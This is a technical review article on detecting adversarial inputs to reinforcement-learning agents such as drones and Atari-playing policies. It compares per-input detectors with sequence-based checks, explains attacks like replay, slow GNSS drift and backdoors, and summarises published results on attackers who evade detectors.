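# Detecting adversarial inputs to sequential decision-making systems: value-consistency checks compared with per-input and other detectors

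## What is being attacked, and what must a detector do?

A sequential decision-making system, or agent, repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. Drones, mobile robots and power-grid controllers can all work this way, and engineers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Because the agent acts on its observations, an attacker can change what it does without touching the rule it follows, for example by forging a position signal or altering a camera image too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial-input detection is the attempt to notice such tampering while the agent is running, early enough to respond.

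A per-input detector scores each observation alone, while a sequence-based detector scores whether several steps are consistent with each other, for example whether a drone could have flown from its last reported position to its current one. The value-consistency check is a sequence-based detector that monitors the agent's own running predictions of how much reward it will collect. The practical questions are whether such a check catches attacks that other detectors miss, and whether it still does once the attacker knows about it.

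### A drone that steers by satellite position

Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, simulates a four-rotor drone that has to reach a goal without hitting other aircraft. Its accelerometers provide readings more often than its satellite receiver. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for combining noisy measurements, predicts position and velocity from the accelerometer readings and corrects the prediction at each satellite fix. A trained neural network then receives twelve numbers: the direction and distance to the goal, the relative position and the velocity of the nearest obstacle, and the drone's own estimated velocity. It outputs a desired velocity, which conventional flight controllers turn into motor thrust. The network therefore relies on the filter's estimate of the drone's position, which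 may be wrong.

The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the true situation), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent receives an observation instead of the state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its general case. The neural network in the drone is its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The reward rises as the drone nears the goal and falls when it flies too close to an obstacle, flies fast, changes its commands abruptly or collides.

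Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. The value V(s) is the total that the agent can expect from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The Bellman equation ties the value of one state to the value of the next:

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

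Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state that follows. Suppose the drone receives a reward of 10 for the step that reaches the goal and −1 for every other step, and γ is 0.9. One step from the goal, the value is 10. Two steps away it is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and three steps away it is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. When the drone is two steps away, hovering for one step has a Q of −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, compared with 8 for flying on, so the better policy is to fly on. A real agent learns approximate values with a neural network called the critic. Most value-consistency checks monitor the temporal-difference error, which is the mismatch between neighbouring estimates.

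### Where an attacker can get in

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter the state as the agent receives it, the action, the reward or the model itself. Detection depends just as much on what the attacker can read and which signals remain unaltered.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives the formal model for **small perturbations of observations**. The adversary replaces the agent's observation with another from an allowed set, while the environment continues from the true state. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version in which the attacker can read the true state and, in the strongest attacks, also the agent's Q function. The attacker can shift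 each coordinate of the observation by at most a fixed budget ε. It cannot change the rewards or the dynamics, so it can do harm only by making the agent choose bad actions.

Schott and colleagues write that a perturbed observation affects the rest of the run only if it changes the agent's decision at that step, which is true for an agent with no memory. The drone's filter, however, carries its position estimate forward. A shifted satellite fix moves that estimate, and the next prediction starts from it, so a shift too small to alter the present command can still matter later. Panda searched for bounded shifts that would reduce the drone's reward the most while rarely triggering the filter's own consistency test. Under these shifts, mission success fell from about 98% to 28–29%, and the median collision rate rose from 2% to 70–72%.

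**Forged feedback.** A man-in-the-middle attacker controls the link between the agent and the machine it operates. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) describes two phases. The attacker first eavesdrops, recording states and actions. Then it takes over the controls, drives the machine towards a catastrophic state, and sends the agent false readings that look like normal operation. The attacker is limited by its knowledge of the system, not by a budget on the size of the forgery. A replay attack needs no such knowledge because it plays back old recordings. A statistical-duplicate attack assumes perfect knowledge, and a learning-based attack uses whatever model the attacker could build while eavesdropping.

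**Altered actions.** In the attack described in *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026), the attacker overwrites a drone's commands (pitch, roll, thrust and a speed gain) in memory, after the policy has written them and before the motors act on them. The sensors and the policy stay intact, so, as *ASGARD* notes, any check on the policy's inputs still looks normal. This holds at the moment of the attack, but afterwards the drone moves differently from the way the policy commanded, which gives a check that compares commands with later motion a mismatch to detect. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change the observations but not the dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which change the dynamics. An overwritten command is a semantic anomaly, because the same command from the policy now has a different effect.

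**Altered rewards.** In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who reads each state, action and reward during training and gives the learner a different reward, to make it adopt a policy the attacker has chosen. They proved that some problems in one mathematically tractable class resist this attack, because any successful attempt must change the rewards by a total amount that grows in proportion to the number of training episodes.

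Schott and colleagues leave rewards out of their account of robustness during deployment because, they argue, only training needs rewards. That assumption fails for a value-consistency check, which usually reads a reward at every step of a live run. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) models an attacker who sees the true reward and replaces it with another in a fixed fraction of steps.

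In a **backdoor** attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the finished policy behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary poisoning, which lowers overall performance and is often obvious immediately. *Angel or Demon* (2026) describes two ways to plant a backdoor. The attacker can occasionally insert the trigger during training and raise the reward whenever the agent responds with the target action. The attacker can also edit the stored training records directly, and changing less than 1% of them may be enough.

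Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, transferred a backdoor to a physical wheeled robot. Their attacker could alter only the camera images in 5% of the training steps, not the laser range readings or the rewards. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials without the patch, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy, and carried out the attacker's manoeuvre in 83.5% of trials with it. Backdoors are particularly difficult for value checks if the attacker also raised rewards during training, because the critic has probably learned that obeying the trigger brings high rewards. Its estimates may then be consistent with one another even while the robot drives into a wall.

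### From scores to alarms

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) fits each of eight detectors to normal runs of a simulated lunar lander. Each detector then scores every step, with a higher score meaning more suspicious, and raises an alarm when the score crosses the threshold. The paper sets most thresholds at a high percentile of the scores from normal runs.

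Their benchmark uses faults rather than deliberate attacks, but one fault clearly shows the difference between per-input and sequence-based detectors. In this fault, the detector receives readings that are up to ten steps old. Each stale reading is an ordinary state, so a detector that measures how far a single state lies from the normal range cannot detect the fault. A detector that predicts the next state from the present state and action might detect it, though the best of the eight had only modest success. Replayed sensor data poses the same problem. The consistency test in the drone's filter also counts as sequence-based because, although it examines one satellite fix at a time, it compares each fix with a position predicted from earlier steps.

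Four measures describe how well a detector works:

- The detection rate is the share of attacked cases that trigger an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that do.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random attacked case scores higher than a random clean one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0, and no threshold enters into it.
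- Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the attack to the first alarm.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise alarms too late or too often. In Mittag and colleagues' results, the next-state predictor had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 271.9 steps, where a run with no alarm counted as the maximum of 334. Its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal data, and faulty runs seldom exceeded it until late. A detector built on moving-window statistics had an average AUROC of 0.839 and an average delay of 49.2 steps. When thresholds were instead set to catch 95% of faulty steps, even the better of these two detectors flagged about 38% of clean steps on average.

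AUROC can also be misleadingly high when the faulty and clean steps come from different points in a run. One detector, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories drift apart, reached 0.901 at separating late, faulty steps from early, clean ones. But its scores rise towards the end of any run, and its AUROC fell to 0.539 when the clean steps came from the same point in the run as the faulty ones.

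The choice between counting errors per step and per episode causes more trouble than any of this. If errors were independent, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per step would raise at least one false alarm in about 95% of 300-step flights with no attack (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Cutting that to 1% of flights would require a per-step rate of roughly 1 in 30,000. Real errors tend to cluster, since a gust that makes one reading odd makes the next one odd as well, so fewer flights are affected than independence would predict. The size of this effect depends on the system, so a per-step rate cannot be converted into a per-episode rate without knowing how errors cluster. Detection rates also rise when counted over a whole attack. A detector that catches 2% of attacked steps would catch 87% of 100-step attacks if its errors were independent.

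Panda reports two results against the optimised attacks that cannot be compared directly. Detectors working on windows of filter errors had an AUROC of 0.50–0.56, while two neural-network detectors monitoring the estimated flight path raised an alarm in 10–15% of episodes. The alarm rate is measured per flight, depends on a threshold and comes from different detectors that use a different signal. If clean flights set off alarms just as often, the alarm rate would not show that the detectors can recognise attacks.

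### Resisting an attack, and responding to an alarm

Detection and robust training are the two broad defences. Robust training aims to produce an agent that performs acceptably even under attack. In its most common form, adversarial training, the agent trains against an opponent that picks the worst perturbations it can find. Robust training doesn't flag attacks, and the caution it teaches lowers the agent's performance even when no one is attacking.

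Venkatesh and colleagues examined that cost. Their agent tracks every true state that could explain its observations so far and picks the action whose worst-case value over that set is highest. They ran the same learned Q functions with and without this rule and found that most of the protection came from applying it at test time, and little from training. With no attacker present, the rule made the agent too cautious in one of the three test environments. An alarm could in principle be used to decide when such caution is worthwhile, which is one reason to use the two defences together.

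A detector protects a system only if something acts on its alarm. Mittag and colleagues list deferring, intervening and reverting to a safe controller as possible responses. Schott and colleagues describe safety shields, which replace a dangerous action with a safe one but need someone to specify the danger in advance. A drone that responds to forged satellite fixes by holding its position will hold the wrong one, unless the fallback uses other sensors. Salehi and Pattabiraman reject both halting and landing, and instead use a small network to correct every command before it reaches the motors. With one command channel under attack, their drone completed 95% of missions, compared with 40% for the unprotected controller. With all four under attack, it completed 67%, while the unprotected controller completed none.

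Handing over to a person takes even longer, and the detection delay adds to that time. At ten decisions a second, the average detection delays in the lander benchmark would be about 5 seconds for the window statistics and 27 seconds for the next-state predictor.

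## How do detectors that look at one input work?

Per-input detectors usually score an observation using a trained network, most often the agent's own policy. Most began in image classification, where each picture is classified separately. A policy with a fixed list of actions picks an action for an observation much as a classifier picks a label for a picture, so researchers could adapt the methods with few changes.

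### Distance from normal observations

Distance between raw images is a poor sign of attack, because an attack that shifts every pixel slightly may change the image less than a video game enemy crossing the screen does. Distance detectors therefore usually compare features, which are the numbers in the network's last hidden layer that it uses to choose an action.

Plain distance also treats all features alike, although some vary much more than others in normal operation. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation relative to the normal spread in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance if it is in the first feature, but 0.25 if it is in the second.

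Mittag and colleagues trace the use of this distance on network features to a 2018 detector for image classifiers by Lee and colleagues. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to agents. They record observations while the agent runs, sort them by the action the agent chose, and fit a separate Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions) to the features of each group. A new observation s with features f(s) then gets the score

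M(s) = minimum over actions a of (f(s) − μₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (f(s) − μₐ)

Here the group for action a has mean μₐ and covariance matrix Σₐ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A low score means the observation resembles those that normally lead to at least one of the agent's actions.

The Gaussian assumption also gives a threshold, because it implies that the squared distance from an observation to the centre of its own group follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. For 50 features and a target false-alarm rate α of 5% of clean observations, the threshold is about 67.5. Taking the minimum over all actions can only lower a score, so the true false-alarm rate should be at most 5% if the features are Gaussian and the estimates of μₐ and Σₐ are accurate.

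Those estimates become less accurate if some of the recorded observations were already attacked, because outliers inflate the covariance and make later outliers look normal. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested a robust version, which estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the data.

They trained agents on six Atari games with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested the detectors on sets of frames, half of them abnormal. Some abnormal frames had random pixel noise, some came from a different game, and others were made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. A detector that cannot tell normal frames from abnormal ones scores 50% accuracy on these sets.

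At α = 5% and the smaller attack size, ε = 0.001, the ordinary version reached 88.3–99.4% accuracy on FGSM frames across the six games, and the robust version reached 90.8–99.2%. On the weakest random noise, the ordinary version was at chance in every game, while the robust version reached 63.2–90.1%. On frames from the wrong game, the ordinary version scored below 57% for nine of the twelve pairs of games. The robust version scored above 80% for ten of the pairs, but only 46.4%, slightly below chance, when an agent trained on Asterix was shown Space Invaders frames. A likely reason for this pattern is that a gradient attack is designed to change the agent's decision and so has to shift the features behind it, whereas an unfamiliar picture may leave those features within their normal range.

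Accuracy on a balanced set mixes missed attacks with false alarms, so these figures are not detection rates at a known false-alarm rate. In the racing game Enduro, with α set at 1%, the robust version had an accuracy of 96.5–96.6% at all three attack sizes, the largest of which was fifty times the smallest. Such steady accuracy suggests that the detector caught nearly every attacked frame even at the smallest size and that its errors were false alarms. If so, it flagged about 7% of clean frames, seven times the nominal rate.

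When 10% of the frames used for fitting were attacked, the ordinary version's accuracy on Enduro at ε = 0.001 and α = 5% fell from 99.4% to 66.2%, while the robust version's stayed above 96%. The robust version no longer consistently outperformed the ordinary one when Zhang and colleagues ran the detectors during training, with four of eight parallel copies of each game under attack. They also found that accurate detection in this setting sometimes did little to improve the agent's score.

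Zhang and colleagues' 2024 journal version adds classical control tasks, driving scenarios and a threshold that does not rely on the Gaussian assumption. The threshold uses conformal inference, which ranks a new score among scores from held-out clean data. This should keep the false-alarm rate close to its target as long as clean observations during deployment resemble the held-out ones.

### Predictions on a simplified copy

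Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, started from the observation that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, which leaves an attacker a lot of room to hide a change. Their detector makes a coarser copy of the input, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing neighbouring pixels together, and runs the network on both versions. A normal picture should get nearly the same prediction either way. An attack that depends on fine adjustments may lose its effect in the copy, and then the two predictions differ. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the score as

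score(x) = | g(x) − g(squeeze(x)) |₁

where g(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the possible labels, and the bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If a network with two labels gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the original and 0.2 and 0.8 for the copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, where the maximum is 2.

Xu and colleagues combined several squeezers and detected 98% of attacked images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 85% on two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while flagging around 5% of clean images. The eleven attacks in that test were static, meaning they ignored the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested an attacker who takes the detector into account by looking for an image that the network gives the same wrong label before and after squeezing. Because the two predictions agree, the score stays under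 the threshold.

For an agent, g would be the policy's action probabilities. Squeezing probably suits camera images better than inputs such as the twelve numbers the drone's network receives, because rounding the distance to an obstacle could remove information the policy needs.

### Curvature of the policy's loss

The third method examines how the policy behaves on inputs very close to a given observation. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) defines a loss J(s) = −log π(a*|s), where a* is the action to which the policy π gives the highest probability at observation s. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls.

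The detector computes the gradient ∇J(s), which gives the slope of the loss for each pixel, and takes a small step η in the direction of the gradient's signs. It then compares the loss at the new point with the value that a straight-line extrapolation would predict:

L(s) = J(s + η) − [ J(s) + ∇J(s)·η ]

L is zero if the loss has a constant slope along the step, negative if the loss bends downwards, and positive if it bends upwards. L therefore measures curvature without requiring the full matrix of second derivatives, whose number of entries is the square of the number of pixels. The detector records the mean and standard deviation of L during a clean run. It raises an alarm when a new value is more than t standard deviations from that mean, where the threshold t sets the false-alarm rate.

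Curvature should reveal an attack because of how attackers find their perturbations. An attacker searches around one observation for a nearby point where the policy strongly prefers the wrong action. At a local minimum of the attacker's objective, which combines the loss with a penalty for distance from the original, the loss cannot bend sharply downwards in any direction, since the attacker could still have improved by moving that way. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a lower bound on the curvature at such a point. Clean observations have not been tuned in this way, because training adjusts the network's weights over many observations at once. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks often stop before they reach a minimum, so whether the difference appears in practice has to be tested. It did appear in their games, where L was mostly negative on clean frames and clearly higher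 on attacked ones.

Tests of the detector covered six attacks on agents trained with double deep Q-learning in seven Atari games. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the games, with the threshold set so that 1% of clean observations trigger an alarm. The first-order version is simpler and measures how much the loss changes under a random nudge. The odds-ratio test, by Roth and colleagues, comes from image classification and measures how noise changes the relative odds of the possible labels.

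| Attack | Curvature detector | First-order version | Odds-ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4–100% | 41.3–99.0% | 26.4–91.1% |
| FGSM, repeated with momentum | 91.0–100% | 47.0–99.1% | 49.9–92.9% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5–100% | 57.4–99.7% | 51.7–92.5% |
| DeepFool | 86.0–99.6% | 26.8–93.6% | 23.4–61.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.3–98.8% | 11.9–78.5% | 0.4–11.8% |
| Elastic net | 68.7–94.3% | 21.2–74.3% | 1.4–21.0% |

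The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks, which search for the smallest change that works, are the hardest to detect. The odds-ratio test looks like a usable detector in several games when it is tested only against FGSM, but it detects almost no Carlini–Wagner attacks.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then attacked their own detector. They first tried feature matching, in which the attacker makes the network's outputs on the altered frame resemble its outputs on a clean frame that leads to a different action. This cut the odds-ratio test's detection rate to 0.6–1.6% in six games, but the curvature detector still caught 86.3–98.8%. In a stronger attack, they added L(s) to the quantity that the Carlini–Wagner search minimises, to find changes that were small, effective and normal in curvature. They ran it for up to 30,000 iterations with a wide range of settings. Detection fell from 94.5% to 44.5%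 in Alien and from 72.3% to 38.1% in Seaquest. Across all seven games, the average fell from about 86% to 63%, with the false-alarm rate still at 1%.

In these results, the attacks that were hardest to detect also fooled the agent less often, and the results are limited to settings that lost at most 10% of the attack's impact on the agent's performance. An attacker with a whole episode to work in might accept a larger loss in exchange for fewer alarms, and the experiment does not show how far detection would then fall.

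### Ten detectors that failed

Even the 63% is provisional, because Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past all ten of the detectors they examined. The detectors were built for image classifiers and came from seven then-recent papers. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows the method but not the trained detector, and one who knows everything.

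Several detectors failed against the first of these attackers because the attack was stronger than the ones their inventors had tested them on. One detector, a network that monitored a classifier's inner layers, had caught about 99% of simple attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best reproduction of it caught 81%, while also flagging 28% of clean images. Another detector relied on a statistical difference between clean and attacked digits that came from a quirk of the MNIST dataset. The border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had been changing them.

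To simulate an attacker who knows everything about the detector, Carlini and Wagner added the detector's score to the attack's objective. One defence trained the classifier to give attacked images an extra label, and it caught 98.5% of attacks from attackers unaware of it. The informed attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. Another defence, closely related to the Mahalanobis method, estimates how densely training examples cluster around an image in the classifier's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images scored as more normal than the originals.

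The detector that resisted attack longest ran the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off and flagged images on which the predictions disagreed. It still caught 60% of the images from the first informed attack. Carlini and Wagner traced this failure to an objective that was hard to optimise, replaced it, and then succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to the images had to be about five times larger on CIFAR-10, but people still could not see them.

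That episode is relevant to the curvature detector because the detector's score contains a sign function, which has no useful gradient, so the attack has to use an approximation. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen searched for attacks more thoroughly than most inventors of detectors do, but a detection rate against the best known attack is only an upper limit on the rate against the best possible attack.

### From detecting an attack to resisting it

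Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that works against all changes up to size ε can be converted into a classifier that resists all changes up to ε/2. This is a general reason to be suspicious of detectors, which many researchers had turned to because detection looked easier than building a classifier that gives the right answer under attack.

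The conversion runs the detector on an image x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from a clean image x.

1. If the detector accepts x̂, output the label it gives.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within range and a good detector accepts clean images. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x. The detector is reliable up to that distance, so any image it accepts there has the correct label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

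The theorem applies only if the size of a change is measured by a true distance, for which going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The usual measures of pixel change qualify, but the size of a patch does not, so the theorem does not cover attacks like the printed floor patch that triggered the robot's backdoor. The search in the second step is also far too slow to run in practice. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power, and the conversion needs no additional data. So if a detector's results imply a much better classifier than anyone has built, the detector may be a breakthrough, but more probably nobody has attacked it properly.

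He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best of the time. One had been tested against attacks designed to defeat it. It missed at most 19% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at ε = 4 and flagged at most 20% of clean ones, and its classifier mislabelled 5%. Even if these errors never overlap, the detector handles at least 56% of images correctly, which implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at ε = 2, where the best classifier known reached 10%.

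Earlier image-classification versions of two of the methods above are among the 12. The claimed results for the 2018 Mahalanobis detector implied a robust classifier with 81% accuracy, when the best had 59%. Those for feature squeezing on ImageNet implied 67%, when the best had 54%. Roth and colleagues' odds-ratio test was one of the two that passed, but feature matching reduced its detection rate to almost nothing, so a plausible claim may still be false.

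Tramèr's definitions apply to a policy with a fixed list of actions if the action it would take on the clean observation counts as the correct label. A per-input detector that was reliable against every change up to ε would then yield a policy that still takes that action under every change up to ε/2. The curvature results cannot be used directly in this calculation, because the Carlini–Wagner search balances the size of a change against its effect without setting a fixed limit on size. Whether an informed attacker can escape detection altogether is a separate problem that depends on the agent's environment as well as its network.

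### What one observation is enough for

Per-input detectors have practical advantages regardless of how well they detect informed attackers. They can raise an alarm on the first altered observation, before the agent acts on it, whereas a score averaged over a window mixes that observation with normal ones. They also score each observation separately, so an attack missed at one step does not distort the next score.

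Detectors that look at one input need neither rewards nor a model of how the environment changes. Forging the reward signal therefore doesn't help an attacker evade them. A model of the environment can be hard to obtain, and *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* argues that several earlier detectors based on predicted or recorded transitions work only when the agent knows the state perfectly.

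These detectors also need little computation. The Mahalanobis score reuses features that the policy has already computed. With 50 features and 18 actions, it takes roughly 45,000 multiplications. Feature squeezing runs the network once more for each squeezer. The curvature score needs one gradient and two runs of the policy.

Recent work has done more to clarify where such scores apply than to improve them. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the agent meets states it rarely saw in training, and a per-input score is suitable. In the second, actions have different effects than they did in training, and single states can look as ordinary as the stale readings in the lander benchmark. The paper's own detector scores transitions from one state to the next.

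The results of Mittag and colleagues fit this division. Several of their detectors identified altered observations with high accuracy, but changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect. The benchmark's Mahalanobis formula can take either a single state or a transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. The formula is a sequence-based detector when its input is a transition.

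Many agents receive a little history in each input. Atari agents commonly get the last four frames stacked together, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. A detector that scores the stack can notice a sudden jump, and a single altered frame stays in the stack for four decisions. But if the agent acts 15 times a second, four frames cover only about a quarter of a second. A replayed recording is consistent within any four frames, and a forged position that drifts by a few centimetres per step hardly changes within the stack.

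Recurrent policies have a longer memory because they carry an internal summary from step to step, and Schott and colleagues report that this limits the harm from altering a single frame. A distance score computed on such a policy's features would also depend on earlier steps, so it would no longer be a per-input detector. Noise that is correlated from one step to the next is hard to recognise in any single frame. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) got better results by treating the observations as a time series.

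## Why can an attack spread over many steps pass such a detector?

No per-input detector can catch an attack that changes only the order or timing of observations and keeps their usual mix, because each observation looks normal on its own.

### Ordinary readings in the wrong order

Suppose a sensor's clean signal alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, and an agent must press one button for 0 and another for 1. An attacker replaces the signal with fair coin flips. Half the flips are wrong, so the agent presses the wrong button half the time. Yet about half the readings are still zeros and half are ones, as in the clean signal. Unless the detector also keeps count of the steps, any score it computes from one reading has the same distribution with and without the attack, so its AUROC is 0.5 regardless of the amount of training data or the size of the network.

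A detector that checks successive pairs can raise an alarm whenever two neighbouring readings match, because they never match in the clean signal. Two coin flips differ half the time, so the attack passes one check with probability 1/2 and n successive checks with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 for n = 10.

Real sensors make errors, so a match does not prove an attack. If the clean signal failed to alternate in 1% of pairs, independently each time, a detector that raised an alarm at the first match would do so in about 10% of clean ten-pair windows. Waiting for a second match would cut that to 0.4%, but the attack would then go undetected through ten pairs about 1.1% of the time.

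The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts the argument in general form. D(P‖Q) measures how strongly data from a distribution P count, on average, as evidence for P over another distribution Q. It is the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over data x drawn from P, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. Let P describe the clean signal and Q the attacked one. For two successive readings, the chain rule splits the divergence into two parts:

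D(P(x₁, x₂) ‖ Q(x₁, x₂)) = D(P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)) + average over x₁ of D(P(x₂ | x₁) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁))

The first term compares single readings, and the second compares what follows a given reading. In the example, the first term is zero. For the second term, the next reading is certain under the clean signal but has probability 1/2 under the coin, so each pair contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Ten pairs contribute 10 bits, which matches the survival probability of 2⁻¹⁰. An attacker can keep the first term at zero and still do harm, because the harm depends on whether a reading is right for the true state, which can't be determined from a single reading.

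Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, prove a similar result for any detector that receives only a summary of the data. If the attack leaves the summary unchanged, the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate. They worked with event cameras, which record the time of each change in brightness instead of taking whole frames. Their attacks changed the times of some events but not the number of events in each time window. One network misclassified about 82% of the hand-gesture clips it had classified correctly before the attack.

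The same attacks became detectable when Dipu and colleagues shifted, shortened or overlapped the windows. When they also required the attacks to stay hidden from additional sets of windows at once, the success rate against that network fell from 74.9% to 61.9% and then to 37.2%. Checking the same data with a second set of windows therefore limits the attacker, even if it doesn't stop the attack.

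### Replayed recordings

Each replayed observation is ordinary on its own, like the stale readings in the lander benchmark, so a per-input detector detects nothing abnormal.

Many sequence-based detectors also fail. A common one in control engineering, like the consistency test in the drone's filter, raises an alarm when readings differ too much from predictions. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, recall earlier results showing that, under certain stability conditions, this detector's detection rate falls to its false-alarm rate when an attacker replays recorded readings. The controller bases both its commands and its predictions on the readings it receives. Once its internal estimate has converged to the recorded readings, its predictions match them, while the real machine may be doing something else.

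A trained agent has the same weakness if its policy has no memory and always chooses the same action for the same observation. When an attacker replays recorded observations, the agent repeats the recorded actions, so each combination of observation, action and next observation really occurred. The only irregularity may be the jump where the recording starts. If the policy chooses partly at random, some of its actions will differ from the recorded ones, and the replayed observations will not respond to them.

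Engineers can create that mismatch deliberately by adding a small secret signal, called a watermark, to the commands. They then look for its effect in the readings. Chen and colleagues point out that a watermark also disturbs the machine, so better detection makes control somewhat worse. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (2026) uses secret signals whose values change to check a controller that runs on an outside server, and proves that a replay goes undetected with probability zero in that setting.

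According to *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026), a replay attack also has to use a recording of steady operation to stay hidden. Readings recorded while a car held its lane on a motorway would probably not pass the detector if they were replayed as the car entered a sharp bend.

### Slow drift

Slow drift changes each reading by less than its ordinary noise. Suppose a drone's position readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an attacker has so far shifted them by 10 centimetres. Even a detector that could compare a reading with the true position would reach an AUROC of only about 0.53 on a single reading. A real per-input detector doesn't have the true position, and the shifted reading is also a plausible place for the drone to be.

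Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, simulated this kind of attack on a drone trained by reinforcement learning. Over 50 steps, the reported position moved smoothly from the true one to a point the attacker chose. Detectors that apply thresholds to properties of the satellite signal often missed the attack. Panda and Guo explain that the forged movement resembles natural GPS drift, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) gives the same explanation for drones in general.

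The abnormality is a mismatch between the reported position and the vehicle's movement. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, compare the distance between successive satellite positions with the distance implied by a car's own motion sensors. They argue that one small disagreement may be noise, but repeated disagreements can become reliable evidence. Their method assumes that the attacker has not also tampered with the motion sensors.

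Even a detector that uses earlier steps can miss an attack that changes the reported position slowly enough. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tests a monitor that smooths the differences between a drone's predicted and reported positions. The monitor caught a drift of 1.0 centimetre per second in all ten runs. At 0.5 and 0.25 centimetres per second it caught one run in ten, no better than its false-alarm rate of one in ten clean runs. Ten runs are too few to show exactly how slow a drift must be to escape detection. A slower drift also takes longer to have an effect. At 0.5 centimetres per second, the attacker needs ten minutes to move the reported position by 3 metres.

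### Attacks timed for the steps that matter

An early attack on reinforcement-learning agents altered every frame the agent received. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced a strategically timed attack, which altered frames only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. Timing matters because a wrong move does more harm at some moments than at others. In Pong, for example, it may lose a point when the ball is close to the agent's paddle but does no harm while the ball is far away. Across five Atari games and two types of agent, the timed attack reduced the reward as much as attacking every frame did, while altering about 25% of frames on average.

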